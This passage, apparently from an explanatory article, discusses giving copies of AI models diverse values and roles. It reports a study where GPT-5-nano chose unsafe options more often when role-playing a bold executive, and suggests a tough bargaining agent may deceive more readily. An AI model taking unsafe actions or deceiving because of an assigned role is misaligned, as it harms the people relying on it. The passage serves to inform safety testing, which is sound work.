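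They then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented "diverse values". The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share that included an answer stressing security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Models also learned different people's preferences better from training data collected this way than from answers sampled separately from 21 models without that instruction.

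The model could see its earlier answers while it wrote the next one, which copies working for different users can't do. An operator would have to assign each copy a role, or give the copies a random-number tool so that each could randomise independently. Like a randomised memory layout, this kind of variety doesn't protect against attacks on whatever the copies still share.

A safe model may not stay safe in every role, either. In Pham and colleagues' study of a race to develop AI, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option far more often when playing a bold executive than a cautious one. A bargaining agent told to be tough may likewise be more willing to deceive. Astra's 0.8 per cent describes its behaviour under Gray Swan's instructions, so an operator with ten roles would have to test all ten.
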